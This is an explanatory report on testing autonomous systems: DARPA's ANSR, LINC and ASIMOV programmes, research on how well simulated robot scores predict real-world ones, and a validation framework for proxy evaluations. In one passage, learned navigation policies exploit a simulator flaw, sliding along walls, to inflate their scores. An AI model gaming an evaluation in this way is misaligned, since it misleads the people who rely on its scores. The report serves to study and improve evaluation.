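Some ANSR teams work on assurance rather than the drone's abilities. They have to divide the conditions the drone might meet into an "assured region", where they have evidence that it meets its specification, and regions where they can only estimate the risk. Suppose a team claims that the drone never enters a forbidden zone in winds up to 8 metres per second. The claim is false if the red team makes the drone drift into one at 6 metres per second, even if this happens only once in 5,000 missions and leaves the average score unchanged. A drift at 12 metres per second would not disprove the claim.

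A cautious team could make its safety claim easier to defend by limiting it to easy conditions, such as still air. DARPA anticipated this and asked for an assured region as large as possible relative to the conditions expected on the mission. A red team's failure to find a counterexample is therefore informative only alongside the size of the region it searched, and it also depends on the red team's skill. Bak and Tran's backward search found collisions at speeds where 150 million random ACAS Xu encounters had produced none, so a red team that relied on random scenes could also miss rare failures.

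The tester is the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023). Besides the attacks, its role includes refining the metrics and identifying the baselines. This division of work is sensible, because a developer who picks the baseline can show a tenfold improvement by picking a poor one. The laboratory still needs a baseline that someone has seriously tried to improve, and fixing the weaknesses of a rival method is tedious work that brings little credit.

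DARPA's official programme page, *ANSR*, calls a system trustworthy if it is robust to such changes, backed by an assurance framework, and predictable. These are properties of the machine, whereas ACE studied the pilot's trust. The page gives no scores. DARPA announced the teams in September 2023, and if the planned phases are counted from then, the live phase was due to begin in mid-2026.

### LINC: a robot with water on its back

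LINC aims to keep a vehicle under control after something about it has changed. DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021), the call for bids, mentions a truck with a radar dish bolted on by its crew, a drone that hits a bird, and the ship that ran aground in the Suez Canal. Control software contains a model of how the vehicle responds to commands. When the vehicle changes, the model is wrong, and the operator has to compensate. Software developed under LINC must detect that the vehicle no longer moves as the model predicts, learn a new model from sensor data and adjust the controls while the vehicle keeps going. Later in the programme, other teams were to work on telling the operator what the vehicle can still do safely.

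DARPA planned three phases of the same lengths as ANSR's, but with hardware from the start:

| Phase | Length | Platform | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months | GVR-BOT, a small tracked Army robot | On board or remote, with up to 24 processor cores |
| 1 | 15 months | Something more complex, such as an electric pick-up truck with a large water container | A phone and the vehicle's own computer |
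| 2 | 15 months | A military system of similar complexity, at realistic speeds | On board, possibly with a small server added |

The GVR-BOT is 68 centimetres long and weighs about ten kilograms without batteries. It is a good first stand-in because testers can tip it over repeatedly without hurting anyone or spending much.

The government's test team imitates damage and modifications by adding what DARPA calls "hindrances". It can load the robot on one side, change how strongly the motors respond to a command, switch off sensors or make the footing less secure, and it can change these hindrances during a run. One planned device was a water tank on top of the robot, with a valve that the testers open by remote control. DARPA told developers not to use a camera to watch the load, and said movement inside it would not be visible anyway, so the software has to infer the change from how the robot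 moves.

A short calculation shows why the tank is an effective test. On a sideways slope, a slow-moving robot tips over when the slope exceeds

$$\theta_{\text{tip}} = \arctan\left(\frac{w/2 - s}{h}\right)$$

where $w$ is the robot's width, $h$ the height of its centre of gravity and $s$ the distance by which that centre has shifted downhill. The GVR-BOT is 40.5 centimetres wide. If its centre of gravity is 10 centimetres above the ground, it tips at about 64 degrees. Suppose a full tank raises the centre to 25 centimetres. The limit falls to 39 degrees, which is still enough for the 35-degree tilts that DARPA told developers to expect. If the water then runs to the lower side and shifts the centre by three centimetres, the limit drops to 34.6 degrees and the robot falls over. Software with a fixed model would drive onto that slope, and software that had noticed the robot leaning further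 than usual could steer around it.

DARPA scheduled seven practice exercises and three tests. Before an exercise, the developers receive the exact dimensions of the course and limits on the terrain. Before a test at the end of a phase, they receive neither, and the course may contain challenges that no exercise included. In the first two phases, they also have to install their software and any permitted extra sensors on the test team's robot instead of using their own. The tests will therefore reveal whether a developer has tuned the software to the quirks of one robot.

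Developers know more in advance about the hindrances than about the course. DARPA listed the main types in the call for bids, including the tank and its valve, and developers gain experience of them in the exercises. They have not seen the particular combination, its strength or when it starts. Success therefore supports a claim about new combinations of known types of hindrance. LINC's stated purpose was to handle "events not predicted at design time", and to get evidence about those, a test team would have to keep at least one type of hindrance secret until the day of the test.

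Evaluators record the time to complete each trial and the number of upsets or failures. Both are easy to observe, and upsets have excellent construct validity as a measure of lost control. The two metrics can conflict, because a robot that moves very slowly will rarely fall over but will take longer to finish. If one team finishes in four minutes with two upsets and another takes nine minutes with none, the better result depends on whether the mission favours stability, as when the robot is carrying ammunition, or speed, as when it is being chased.

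A person also steers the robot by remote control, so a skilled driver can make mediocre software look good. DARPA's condition for moving beyond phase 0 helps, because it required developers to keep the robot under control in circumstances "that would otherwise cause the system to fail". To show that, testers have to run the same robot over the same course with the new software switched off, ideally with the same driver. This is a better baseline than any in ANSR's targets, because only the new software differs and nobody can weaken the baseline by choosing a poor competitor.

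DARPA also made a successful test at the end of phase 0 a condition for continuing the programme, priced each later phase as a separate option, and planned to drop some teams after phase 1. Neema's briefing on Assured Autonomy listed no penalty for missing milestones, so teams in that programme had less reason to worry about poor results.

### ASIMOV: scoring ethical difficulty

ANSR and LINC measure what a machine does. Under ASIMOV (*Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values*), the developers build only a benchmark for autonomous weapons, and DARPA scores that benchmark.

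DARPA's call for bids, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), sets out two 12-month phases. Each developer starts with the US Defense Department's five principles for AI (responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and breaks each one down into things a tester can observe, such as whether the software checked a list of protected sites or considered how much force was proportionate. The benchmark then rates how ethically difficult a scenario is and how well a given algorithm performs in it. The result is a set of levels, one for each principle, modelled on the *technology readiness levels* that engineers use to describe how close an invention is to practical use.

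DARPA defined three metrics for the benchmarks:

| Metric | Meaning | DARPA's example | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios the benchmark can measure | 800 of 1,000 scenarios: 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of slightly varied trials with the right level | 30 of 50 trials: 60% | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | Reduction in the inputs the benchmark needs | From 100 inputs to 40: 2.5 | None | To be decided |

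The repeatability targets match the shares of a normal distribution within one and two standard deviations of the mean, which may be where they came from. The compactness rule is odd because a reduced benchmark has to keep only 90% of its phase 1 coverage. If that coverage is 80%, the reduced benchmark needs only 72%, well below the 95% that DARPA wanted from the full version in the same phase.

A more serious problem is that a useless benchmark could do very well, such as one that gives level 5 on all five principles to every scenario and every algorithm. DARPA counts a scenario as covered if the benchmark measures it "correctly, or without outputting an error". This benchmark never outputs an error, so its coverage is 100%. In DARPA's example of repeatability, a trial counts if it returns the same scores as the others, and here all trials do. The benchmark also needs no inputs, so it could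 not be more compact.

DARPA's formula for repeatability requires the "correct" level, which would exclude this benchmark, but somebody has to decide which level is correct. The developers propose the breakdown of the principles, the test criteria and even the ground truth. Military users decide how many conditions the benchmark must cover, and DARPA expected more than 100. A government team judges whether the coverage is acceptable and can add its own scenarios. A separate group of advisers on ethics, law and society reviews the scenes and the scores "from a human vantage point", but DARPA decides what to do with the advice. The reference judgement is therefore a negotiated opinion, within the limits of the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

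### No centreline to measure from

With TaxiNet, anyone can check the network's estimate by measuring the aircraft's distance from the centreline. There is no comparable measurement for ethical difficulty. Casualties can be counted, but the count isn't enough to judge a decision. If two weapons each strike an empty building and only one checked for civilians first, most people would judge the two decisions very differently, even though the outcome is the same. A careful decision can also lead to deaths that nobody could have foreseen.

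In phase 2, DARPA planned to compare the developers' artificial scenes with data from real sensors. That checks whether a simulated tank looks like a tank in infrared, but not whether a scenario should be rated level 4 or level 7. DARPA accepted that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce real sensors, but argued that this matters less here because ASIMOV is about how a weapon reasons, not how well it recognises objects. Separating reasoning from recognition resembles the assumption of perfect perception in ANSR's threads and has the same weakness, because a weapon that mistakes an ambulance for a truck may reason correctly from that mistake and still make the wrong decision.

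Even repeatability is hard to interpret, because only some small changes to a scene should change the ethical level. Switching from an infrared image to a radar image shouldn't, and a benchmark that gives a different result has a fault. But the level should change if a family moves 30 metres closer to the target, and a benchmark that ignores such changes can score highly for repeatability while giving wrong results.

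The best available check is probably agreement among people. DARPA could ask two panels of military lawyers and officers to rate the same scenarios independently. If the panels agree on 70% of the levels, a claim that the benchmark is "95% correct" has no clear meaning, because it depends on which panel supplied the answers. If they agree on 95%, the measure still isn't tied to a physical quantity, but it captures something that informed people recognise.

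DARPA justified the attempt by arguing that military testers will have to assess autonomous weapons anyway, and at present they have no common language for it. People have debated the ethics of autonomous machines since at least 1942, when Isaac Asimov published his laws of robotics, but DARPA complained that the debate has stayed qualitative, with nothing that an independent tester could verify. DARPA chose weapons because they are the hardest case. It also pointed out that shared standards often come before wide use of a technology, as with wifi and mobile phones.

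The comparison with technology readiness levels is stronger than it may seem, because engineers assign those levels by judgement too. The scale is useful because everyone knows roughly what a 6 means, and ASIMOV could be useful in a similar way if it got testers to agree on which questions to ask. It also requires developers to specify "test ports", the internal information that an algorithm must expose before anyone can judge its decisions. A list of those would be valuable to a weapons tester even if nobody trusted the scores. The danger is that people will give a score with a decimal point more authority than a committee's opinion, even though these scores are based on a committee's opinion.

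### Who controls the test

The three programmes differ most in how much of the test the developers control:

| | ANSR | LINC | ASIMOV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scenarios | STR, with changes by the red team | Government test team | Developers, with additions by the government team |
| Whose platform or simulator | STR and Microsoft's | The test team's vehicle | The developer's own |
| Who supplies the standard of comparison | Johns Hopkins laboratory | The same vehicle without the new software | Developers propose it, and the government team and users review it |
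| What developers know beforehand | The simulator and thousands of training scenarios | The types of hindrance, but not the final course | Most of the scenarios, since they generate them |

Of the three programmes, LINC gives developers the least control over their own evaluation. They don't choose the course, the robot or the disruptions, and a robot that tips onto its side has failed regardless of who judges it. In ANSR, one contractor sets the problem and another attacks the solutions, so developers don't set their own tests. Assured Autonomy had let its tool builders propose their own metrics, but ANSR gave that task to the tester.

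Of the three programmes, ASIMOV gives developers the most control over how they are evaluated, since each supplies the benchmark, the simulator that generates the scenes and a first version of the right answers. The government team can reject a benchmark or test it on new scenarios, and it runs the final evaluations. But when a developer disagrees, the team can't point to a visible failure like an overturned robot.

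Independent testing also has drawbacks. LINC's test team has to understand every developer's method in depth to design courses that stress the software. A course aimed at one team's weakness is good for finding faults but poor for ranking teams, unless every team drives every course. The testers in all three programmes also work for DARPA, or under contract to it, and DARPA wants the programmes to succeed.

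## Robots scored both in simulation and in the real world

ANSR's developers have reported scores from a simulator, whereas LINC's test team planned to use a real robot from the first phase. Other robotics researchers run the same software in simulation and on a real robot, then measure how well the simulated score predicts the real one. This requires a robot that can fail hundreds of times without hurting anyone, so the best evidence comes from small wheeled robots and tabletop arms, not from aircraft like the X-62A.

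### One room, scanned and real

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, set up cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, scanned it with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat, a simulator for indoor navigation. Nine learned policies then drove a robot along the same routes in the room and in the simulator. Each policy was tested three times on each of five routes in each of three obstacle layouts. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal. The 405 real runs took about 40 hours, and the simulated ones took less than a minute.

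The researchers first used much the same simulator settings as a 2019 navigation contest. With these settings, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between the two success rates was 0.18, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

The ranking of policies can therefore be useless even when their average score is high. With 45 runs per policy, two failures lower a score from 100% to 96%, so the order near the top depends on a couple of runs. A policy that succeeds half the time on the robot may look as good in simulation as one that succeeds nine times in ten. The ranking can also be wrong when the simulated average matches the real one. If two policies score 90% and 70% on the robot but 70% and 90% in simulation, the averages are equal, but a developer who picks the policy with the higher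 simulated score gets the worse one.

Part of the problem was how Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall at an angle slid along it, while the real robot's bump sensors made it stop. Policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Kadian and colleagues also gave successful runs more credit for shorter routes, and the simulator measured each slide as a straight line from start to end. That line could pass through the wall, so some routes were measured as shorter than the shortest possible one.

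The researchers then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had no sliding and no random error:

| | Contest settings | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation of route scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by route score, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |

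The improvement is large, but Kadian and colleagues used the same nine policies in the same room both to choose the settings and to calculate the new correlations. A new set of policies would probably show a lower correlation. With only nine policies, the usual approximate 95% interval around the 0.844 correlation is also wide, running from 0.41 to 0.97.

The three policies trained with sliding averaged a route score of 0.61 on the real robot, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it, although Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously" there. Sliding mostly inflated the simulated scores. When the researchers switched it off, eight of the nine policies scored lower in the simulated room, including five that had never trained with it.

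### Two measures of agreement

Robot arms are harder to simulate than wheeled robots because they have to grip and move things. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies that had learned from real robots. They adjusted the simulated arm's stiffness and damping until it followed recorded movements of the real arm, and used photographs for the background and the objects' surfaces. They wanted a policy that beats another on the real robot to beat it in simulation too, but did not try to reproduce real success rates exactly.

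They used two measures of agreement. Let $R_i$ be the real success rate of policy $i$, and $S_i$ its simulated one. *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the points $(S_i, R_i)$ follow a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)(S_i - \bar S)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2 \,\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}}$$

where $\bar R$ and $\bar S$ are the averages. The *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) measures how costly the simulator's ranking mistakes are. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real success rates. If the order is right, it is zero. Each policy gets its worst violation against any other, and MMRV is the average over all $N$ policies:

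$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \; |R_i - R_j| \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j)\big]$$

Here are four invented policies and two invented simulators:

| | Real | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 85% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 65% |
| Policy C | 55% | 35% | 30% |
| Policy D | 20% | 5% | 35% |
| Average | 53.75% | 30% | 53.75% |
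| Pearson $r$ | | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| MMRV | | 0.025 | 0.175 |

Simulator 1 swaps B and C, whose success rates on the robot are only five percentage points apart. B and C each get a worst violation of 0.05, and A and D get zero, so the simulator's MMRV is 0.1/4 = 0.025. Simulator 2 swaps C and D, which are 35 points apart, so its MMRV is 0.7/4 = 0.175. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order, is 0.8 for both simulators because each swaps one neighbouring pair. Simulator 1 is better for choosing a policy, even though its success rates are far too low and Simulator 2's average is exactly right.

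Both measures become unreliable when the policies are about equally good. Suppose four policies succeed 50, 52, 54 and 56% of the time. With 50 real trials each, chance alone typically moves a score by about seven points, so $r$ is mostly noise. A simulator that reversed the whole order would still get an MMRV of only 0.05, which looks excellent even though the ranking is wrong. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives similar reasons for using rank-based measures alongside Pearson correlation.

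Li and colleagues reported strong correlations for several openly available policies, over about 1,500 episodes. *AutoEval* (2025), a later paper that two of SIMPLER's developers co-wrote, reported less favourable results. It used real robots that run and score their own trials almost without human help. SIMPLER predicted some of the real results well, such as those for opening a drawer, but one policy did very badly in simulation at putting an aubergine in a sink and often succeeded on the robot. A developer can't know in advance whether a new policy will be another such exception.

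Later simulators have matched real-world results more closely. For picking up objects, *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between its simulated scores and the results of 752 real tasks. The real results came from RoboArena, a project that spreads robot evaluations over many testers, and not from the simulator's developers. The correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but less certain, because fewer real trials were available.

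Some high correlations come from mixing easy and hard tasks. *H2RBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn partly from human demonstrations, tests only four methods per task, too few for a stable rank correlation, so it pools 16 method-task pairs. Suppose that on an easy task, method A scores 90% in reality and 80% in simulation, while method B scores 80% in reality and 90% in simulation. On a hard task, A scores 20% in reality and 10% in simulation, while B scores 10% in reality and 20% in simulation. The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.96, even though the simulation ranks the wrong method first on both tasks. *H2RBench* also reports MMRV for individual tasks, which would reveal such a reversal.

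### Scoring robots inside a learned world model

SIMPLER and similar simulators need a three-dimensional model of every object, whereas a learned world model can start from a picture. It takes the current camera images and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The policy reacts to those images, and the cycle repeats.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team (2025) adapted a video generator in this way and checked its predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typing errors or were in another language. People watched each eight-second generated video and marked it as a success or a failure. The predicted ranking of the eight versions was accurate, but the predicted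 success rates were lower than the real ones.

The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They used an image editor to make each change in the picture and rebuilt the scene with real objects. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the toys would affect it least and the unfamiliar objects most. The Pearson correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV 0.06, though a correlation over so few kinds of change is weak evidence. The generated videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot often went for a more familiar banana instead.

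*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used a different world model and compared policies on four real tasks, each from 20 starting arrangements. Scores in the world model correlated strongly with scores on the robot but were slightly higher, the opposite of the earlier world model's error. Because the error can go in either direction, no general rule can correct for it, and each world model needs its own real trials.

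### Do the same failures happen on the robot?

A robot's real and simulated success rates can match even when the failures differ. If a robot drops three cups out of ten, and the world model shows it failing to grasp three out of ten, both score 70%, but an engineer relying on the world model's videos would repair the wrong part. A world model could also match the success rate while showing failures at the wrong stage of the task or under the wrong conditions.

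A more specific fault is optimism. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) shows that released world models can generate a successful-looking outcome for movements that are known to fail. The researchers tried to repair this by training the models further on altered movements that fail, such as gripping too weakly or letting go too early. When they left one of these two types of failure out of the training, the models improved only partly on that type. They also warn that a drop in optimism can overstate the repair, because a model may predict less success for every movement, including those that work.

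Researchers sometimes claim stronger evidence than exists. Akinwande and colleagues, whose world model for the braking car was discussed earlier, write that failures found in world models "have been shown to transfer" to real systems. They cite *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), but that paper reports a different experiment.

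Ward and colleagues built a runtime monitor for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre while a technician steers it from more than 7,000 miles away. They trained a world model only on normal runs. The monitor signals a failure, usually a dropped cable, when the model's predictions of the next camera images are unusually uncertain. On average it classified 92% of test runs correctly, but there were only 16 runs, nine failures and seven normal. All the failures happened on the real robot. Ward and colleagues did not look for failures in the world model and then try to reproduce them, so their result supports using world models as monitors but does not show whether failures found in a world model transfer to the real robot.

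The Gemini Robotics Team generated scenes containing a hazard, such as a knife or a hot object, with requests that left room for a dangerous choice. They ran the policy in a world model, looked for unsafe behaviour, and reproduced examples of it on the real robot. These examples show that some failures transfer, but not how often. To measure that, researchers would have to try to reproduce every failure they found and count those that did not occur on the robot. They would also have to test scenes in which the world model had shown no failure, since a model that predicts safe behaviour too often is most likely to miss failures there.

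### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

A simulator with a known bias is still useful if researchers can measure the bias. To do this, they run some trials twice, once on the robot and once in simulation, with the same object in the same position. Suppose they have $n$ such pairs with real scores $R_i$ and simulated scores $S_i$, plus $N$ further simulated runs with scores $S'_j$. They can then estimate the policy's real average as

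$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} S'_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (R_i - S_i)$$

The first term is the simulated average, and the second is the average amount by which the simulator is wrong. The variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) \approx \frac{\operatorname{Var}(S)}{N} + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R - S)}{n}$$

Without the simulator, the variance would be $\operatorname{Var}(R)/n$. Running many simulations makes the first term tiny, so the method saves real trials only if the differences between real and simulated scores vary less than the real scores. The correction completely removes a constant error, such as simulated scores that are always 20 points too low, but a simulator that scores too low for cups and too high for spoons is much less useful.

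Writing out $\operatorname{Var}(R - S)$ shows what the simulator has to achieve. With $\rho$ as the correlation between real and simulated scores, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$ as their standard deviations, the condition is

$$\rho > \frac{\sigma_S}{2\sigma_R}$$

If real and simulated scores have equal variance, $\rho$ must exceed 0.5. This correlation is across trials of a *single* policy, whereas the studies above mostly compared different policies. A simulator may rank policies perfectly and still fail to predict which objects one of them will drop.

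Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied this method to a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a digital copy of each. For the extra simulated runs, they took objects from an online collection. They tested two policies, one trained only to put a tomato on a plate and a more general one called $\pi_0$, which they had fine-tuned on seven objects. Scores ran from 0 for no grasp to 1 for complete success, and each experiment used 60 pairs:

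| Policy | Average real score | Correlation $\rho$ | Var(real) | Var(real − sim) | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.246 | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| $\pi_0$, four starting positions | 0.825 | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
| $\pi_0$, three easier positions | 0.983 | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

For the tomato policy, the 700 extra simulated runs averaged 0.174, and the paired simulated runs averaged 0.188. The corrected estimate is 0.174 + (0.246 − 0.188) = 0.232. The second term of its variance is 0.054/60 = 0.0009. The first is at most about 0.0002, the largest value possible for 700 scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.174. The total is therefore at most about 0.0011. Getting that variance without a simulator would take 0.104/0.0011, or roughly 94 real trials instead of 60, so the formula predicts a reduction of about 36%. Badithela and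 colleagues report a smaller reduction because they used confidence intervals that are guaranteed to hold for small samples, while the variance formula has no such guarantee.

For $\pi_0$ in the three easier positions, the same calculation gives a variance of at least 0.029/60 = 0.00048, compared with 0.014/60 = 0.00023 from the real trials alone. Using the simulator doubles the variance, however many simulated runs are added, and matching the precision of 60 ordinary trials would take about 124 pairs. The simulated average was only five points too low. But $\pi_0$ succeeded almost every time on the real robot, which left little variation to predict, and its failures in simulation were on different objects from its real failures.

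### What the pairs have to cover

The method assumes that all trials, real and simulated, are random draws from the conditions in which the robot will work. Badithela and colleagues could satisfy this only approximately, because the extra objects came from a different collection. For $\pi_0$ in four positions, the paired simulated runs averaged 0.820, but the extra ones averaged 0.772. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.777, nearly five points below the score on the robot. This adjustment is useful if the robot will handle objects like those in the online collection, but it is an error introduced by the simulator if the robot will handle objects like the 120 on the researchers' table.

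The same applies to lighting, surfaces and everything else that affects the robot. If a team paired simulated and real TaxiNet runs only in the morning, it would measure the simulator's error in morning light and apply it to the afternoon, when the aircraft's shadow moves across the camera image.

Rare failures are a harder problem. If a policy fails once in 1,000 trials, the chance that 60 pairs include a failure is about 6%. Most teams would see 60 successes on the robot and 60 in simulation. The measured differences would all be zero, so the simulator would look perfect under the variance formula. But by the formula for failure-free trials, the simulator could still miss real failures in up to 4.9% of runs, at 95% confidence. A million simulated runs without a failure would not lower that figure. To show that the real failure rate is below one in 1,000, the team would need about 3,000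 pairs without a disagreement, which is as many real trials as it would need without a simulator.

Badithela and colleagues suggest that future work could improve on drawing real trials at random by choosing those where the simulator is most likely to be wrong. This could find rare failures sooner if engineers have some idea where to look, for example because the simulated robot nearly dropped a certain kind of object. It would not help find failures that have no warning signs in simulation.

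## The cases compared: when a proxy result says something about a platform

Badithela and colleagues could correct their simulator because they ran the same trials on a real robot. Most of the other cases lack such paired trials, but in several, someone later restored something the proxy had left out.

| Case | The proxy stands for | It leaves out | Metric | Milestone | Effect of restoring a missing element |
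|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet, proof | Taxiing along a whole runway in any light | Shadows, the runway crossing, full-size pictures | Starting states from which the aircraft stays on the runway | None published | In simulated runs with all three, Boeing's larger network left the runway 9.1% of the time |
| TaxiNet, simulated runs | Taxiing a real aircraft | Real camera images and ground handling | Distance from the centreline | Within 1.5 m | A real aircraft taxied, but DARPA gave no distances |
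| Undersea vehicle | Inspecting pipelines at sea | Real sonar, long distances, cracks | Missions completed, distance from the path | None published | A real vehicle saved time and energy, according to DARPA, which gave no figures |
| ACAS Xu networks | Avoiding collisions in flight | The motion of the aircraft | Properties settled within a time limit | None | Collisions, even with perfect sensors |
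| AlphaDogfight | Air combat | Sensor noise, missiles, safety rules | Fights won | None beyond the tournament | Agents flew a real jet, but officials withheld the win rate |
| ANSR, first phase | Scouting a city alone | The effect of the drone's route on what it can recognise | Gain over a baseline, loss in changed scenes | Tenfold gain, loss below 5% | With a different route planner, one team's symbolic software added 21.5 percentage points instead of 0.1 |
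| LINC | Damaged or modified vehicles | Kinds of damage that nobody listed | Time per trial, upsets | A successful test after phase 0 | Not planned, since DARPA announced the main types in advance |
| ASIMOV | Ethical judgement in combat | Errors in recognising targets | Coverage, repeatability | 95% for both in phase 2 | DARPA planned a comparison with real sensor data |
| Robot navigation | A robot in a real room | Stopping on contact with a wall | Success rate | None | The correlation with real success rose from 0.18 to 0.844 |

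In the ACAS Xu, ANSR and navigation rows, the missing element was feedback from the system's own actions, and restoring it changed the results a great deal. That is a good reason to look for missing feedback first. But the table can't show how often an omission is harmless, because researchers are more likely to publish a surprise than a confirmation, and most of the rows without figures concern real military vehicles.

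### From a score to a decision

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, developed a way to judge whether a test result justifies the decision somebody wants to base on it. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain it for doctors and nurses who take tests in simulators. Their examiners have the same problem as DARPA's teams, because they rarely want to know how well someone performs in a simulator. Kane divides the reasoning into four steps:

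1. **Scoring.** The score captures the important aspects of what the examiner observed.
2. **Generalisation.** The score reflects performance across all the similar tests the examiner could have set.
3. **Extrapolation.** Performance in the test reflects performance in real life.
4. **Decision.** That performance is a sound basis for the proposed action.

Suppose an operator wants to let an unmanned aircraft taxi with nobody ready to stop it, and cites as evidence the version of TaxiNet that kept the aircraft on the runway in all but 0.6% of simulated runs.

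X-Plane provides the aircraft's true position, which makes it easy to detect when the aircraft leaves the runway. But a score based only on runway departures would miss an aircraft that stays on the tarmac and rolls into a parked truck. The operator needs evidence that the score covers the important hazards, which could come from comparing it with a list of taxiing accidents compiled by airport engineers.

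For generalisation, the operator needs enough runs and a sensible way of choosing them. With about 4,000 random runs, the 95% interval around 0.6% extends from roughly 0.4% to 0.8%. That is precise, but only for the same mix of scenes. For another mix, the expected failure rate is

$$p = \sum_k w_k\, p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the failure rate in condition $k$ and $w_k$ the share of runs in that condition. If the network failed in 0.1% of dry runs and 1.1% of wet ones, an even mix would give 0.6%, while an airfield with rain on one day in ten would get 0.2%. The operator therefore needs separate failure rates for each condition and a record of local conditions.

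Extrapolating from X-Plane to the real aircraft requires matched runs in both, with the same stretch of runway, hour and starting position. These runs should include the conditions that caused trouble in simulation. Extrapolation is the weakest step in the argument because DARPA's account of the live exercise has no such comparison.

The decision depends on the consequences. At ten taxi runs a day, a 0.6% failure rate means an aircraft leaves the runway about every 17 days. That may be tolerable on a dry lakebed with nobody nearby, but not at a passenger airport. Cook and Hatala illustrate this step with the PSA blood test. The test is reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to unnecessary biopsies and treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient. The TaxiNet score could likewise be a poor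 basis for removing the safety observer but a good one for choosing which network to develop further.

In Kane's method, testers write down their assumptions beforehand and test the most doubtful ones first. Another 100,000 simulated taxi runs would strengthen generalisation, which already has good support, but would leave extrapolation as weak as before. Assessors in medicine make similar mistakes. Cook and Hatala cite a 2013 review of more than 400 studies of simulation-based assessments that found serious and frequent gaps in the evidence.

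### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

A simulated failure is a specific event that an engineer can try to reproduce. A simulated pass supports a claim about the real vehicle only if the simulator includes everything that could have made the vehicle fail. Failures therefore often transfer to the real vehicle more readily than passes, but how much more depends on the simulator.

Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that a vehicle has a certain dangerous defect. They search for it in one of three invented simulators:

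| Simulator | Chance of a simulated failure if the defect exists | Chance if it doesn't | Probability of the defect after a failure | Probability after a clean search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful but incomplete | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |
| Crude | 40% | 30% | 57% | 46% |
| Pessimistic | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |

With the faithful simulator, a failure raises the probability from 50% to 89%, while a clean search lowers it only to 39%. With the crude simulator, neither result changes the probability much. With the pessimistic simulator, a clean search changes it more than a failure does, because the simulator produces failures so readily that a clean search is more surprising.

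Formal verification usually resembles the pessimistic simulator. A successful analysis is strong evidence about the model, but an inconclusive one, like Cai and colleagues' one-step analysis of the braking car, is not evidence of a crash.

Engineers can make a simulated failure more convincing by confirming it on a more faithful model, as Bak and Tran did when they replayed each collision with the original networks. They can also look for its cause. Once Fremont and colleagues traced TaxiNet's afternoon errors to the aircraft's shadow, engineers could check whether a shadow also appears in images from the real wing camera. These checks matter because a policy that fails in simulation may still work on the robot, as often happened with the aubergine in SIMPLER.

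### Choosing the problem

The programmes chose their problems by several criteria, some of them unwritten. A good challenge problem is relevant to a real mission, is open to outside researchers, and has a clear requirement. Its difficulty should be known well enough to set a sensible target, and it should allow larger versions later.

Relevance and access conflict most often. Researchers anywhere can download the ACAS Xu networks, but they are an early prototype. The X-62A is a real fighter with real pilots, but outsiders can't repeat its flights. Assured Autonomy compromised by requiring unclassified military vehicles.

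Choosing a benchmark for its clear requirement can also mean choosing a less relevant one. Topcu and colleagues call the lack of clear, usable requirements for new kinds of autonomous systems a significant bottleneck for verification, and suggest that shared requirements could drive research as datasets have in machine learning. TaxiNet's limit of 1.5 metres is clear enough to program. ASIMOV's subject matters more than an aircraft's position on a runway, but there is no agreed set of correct answers for it.

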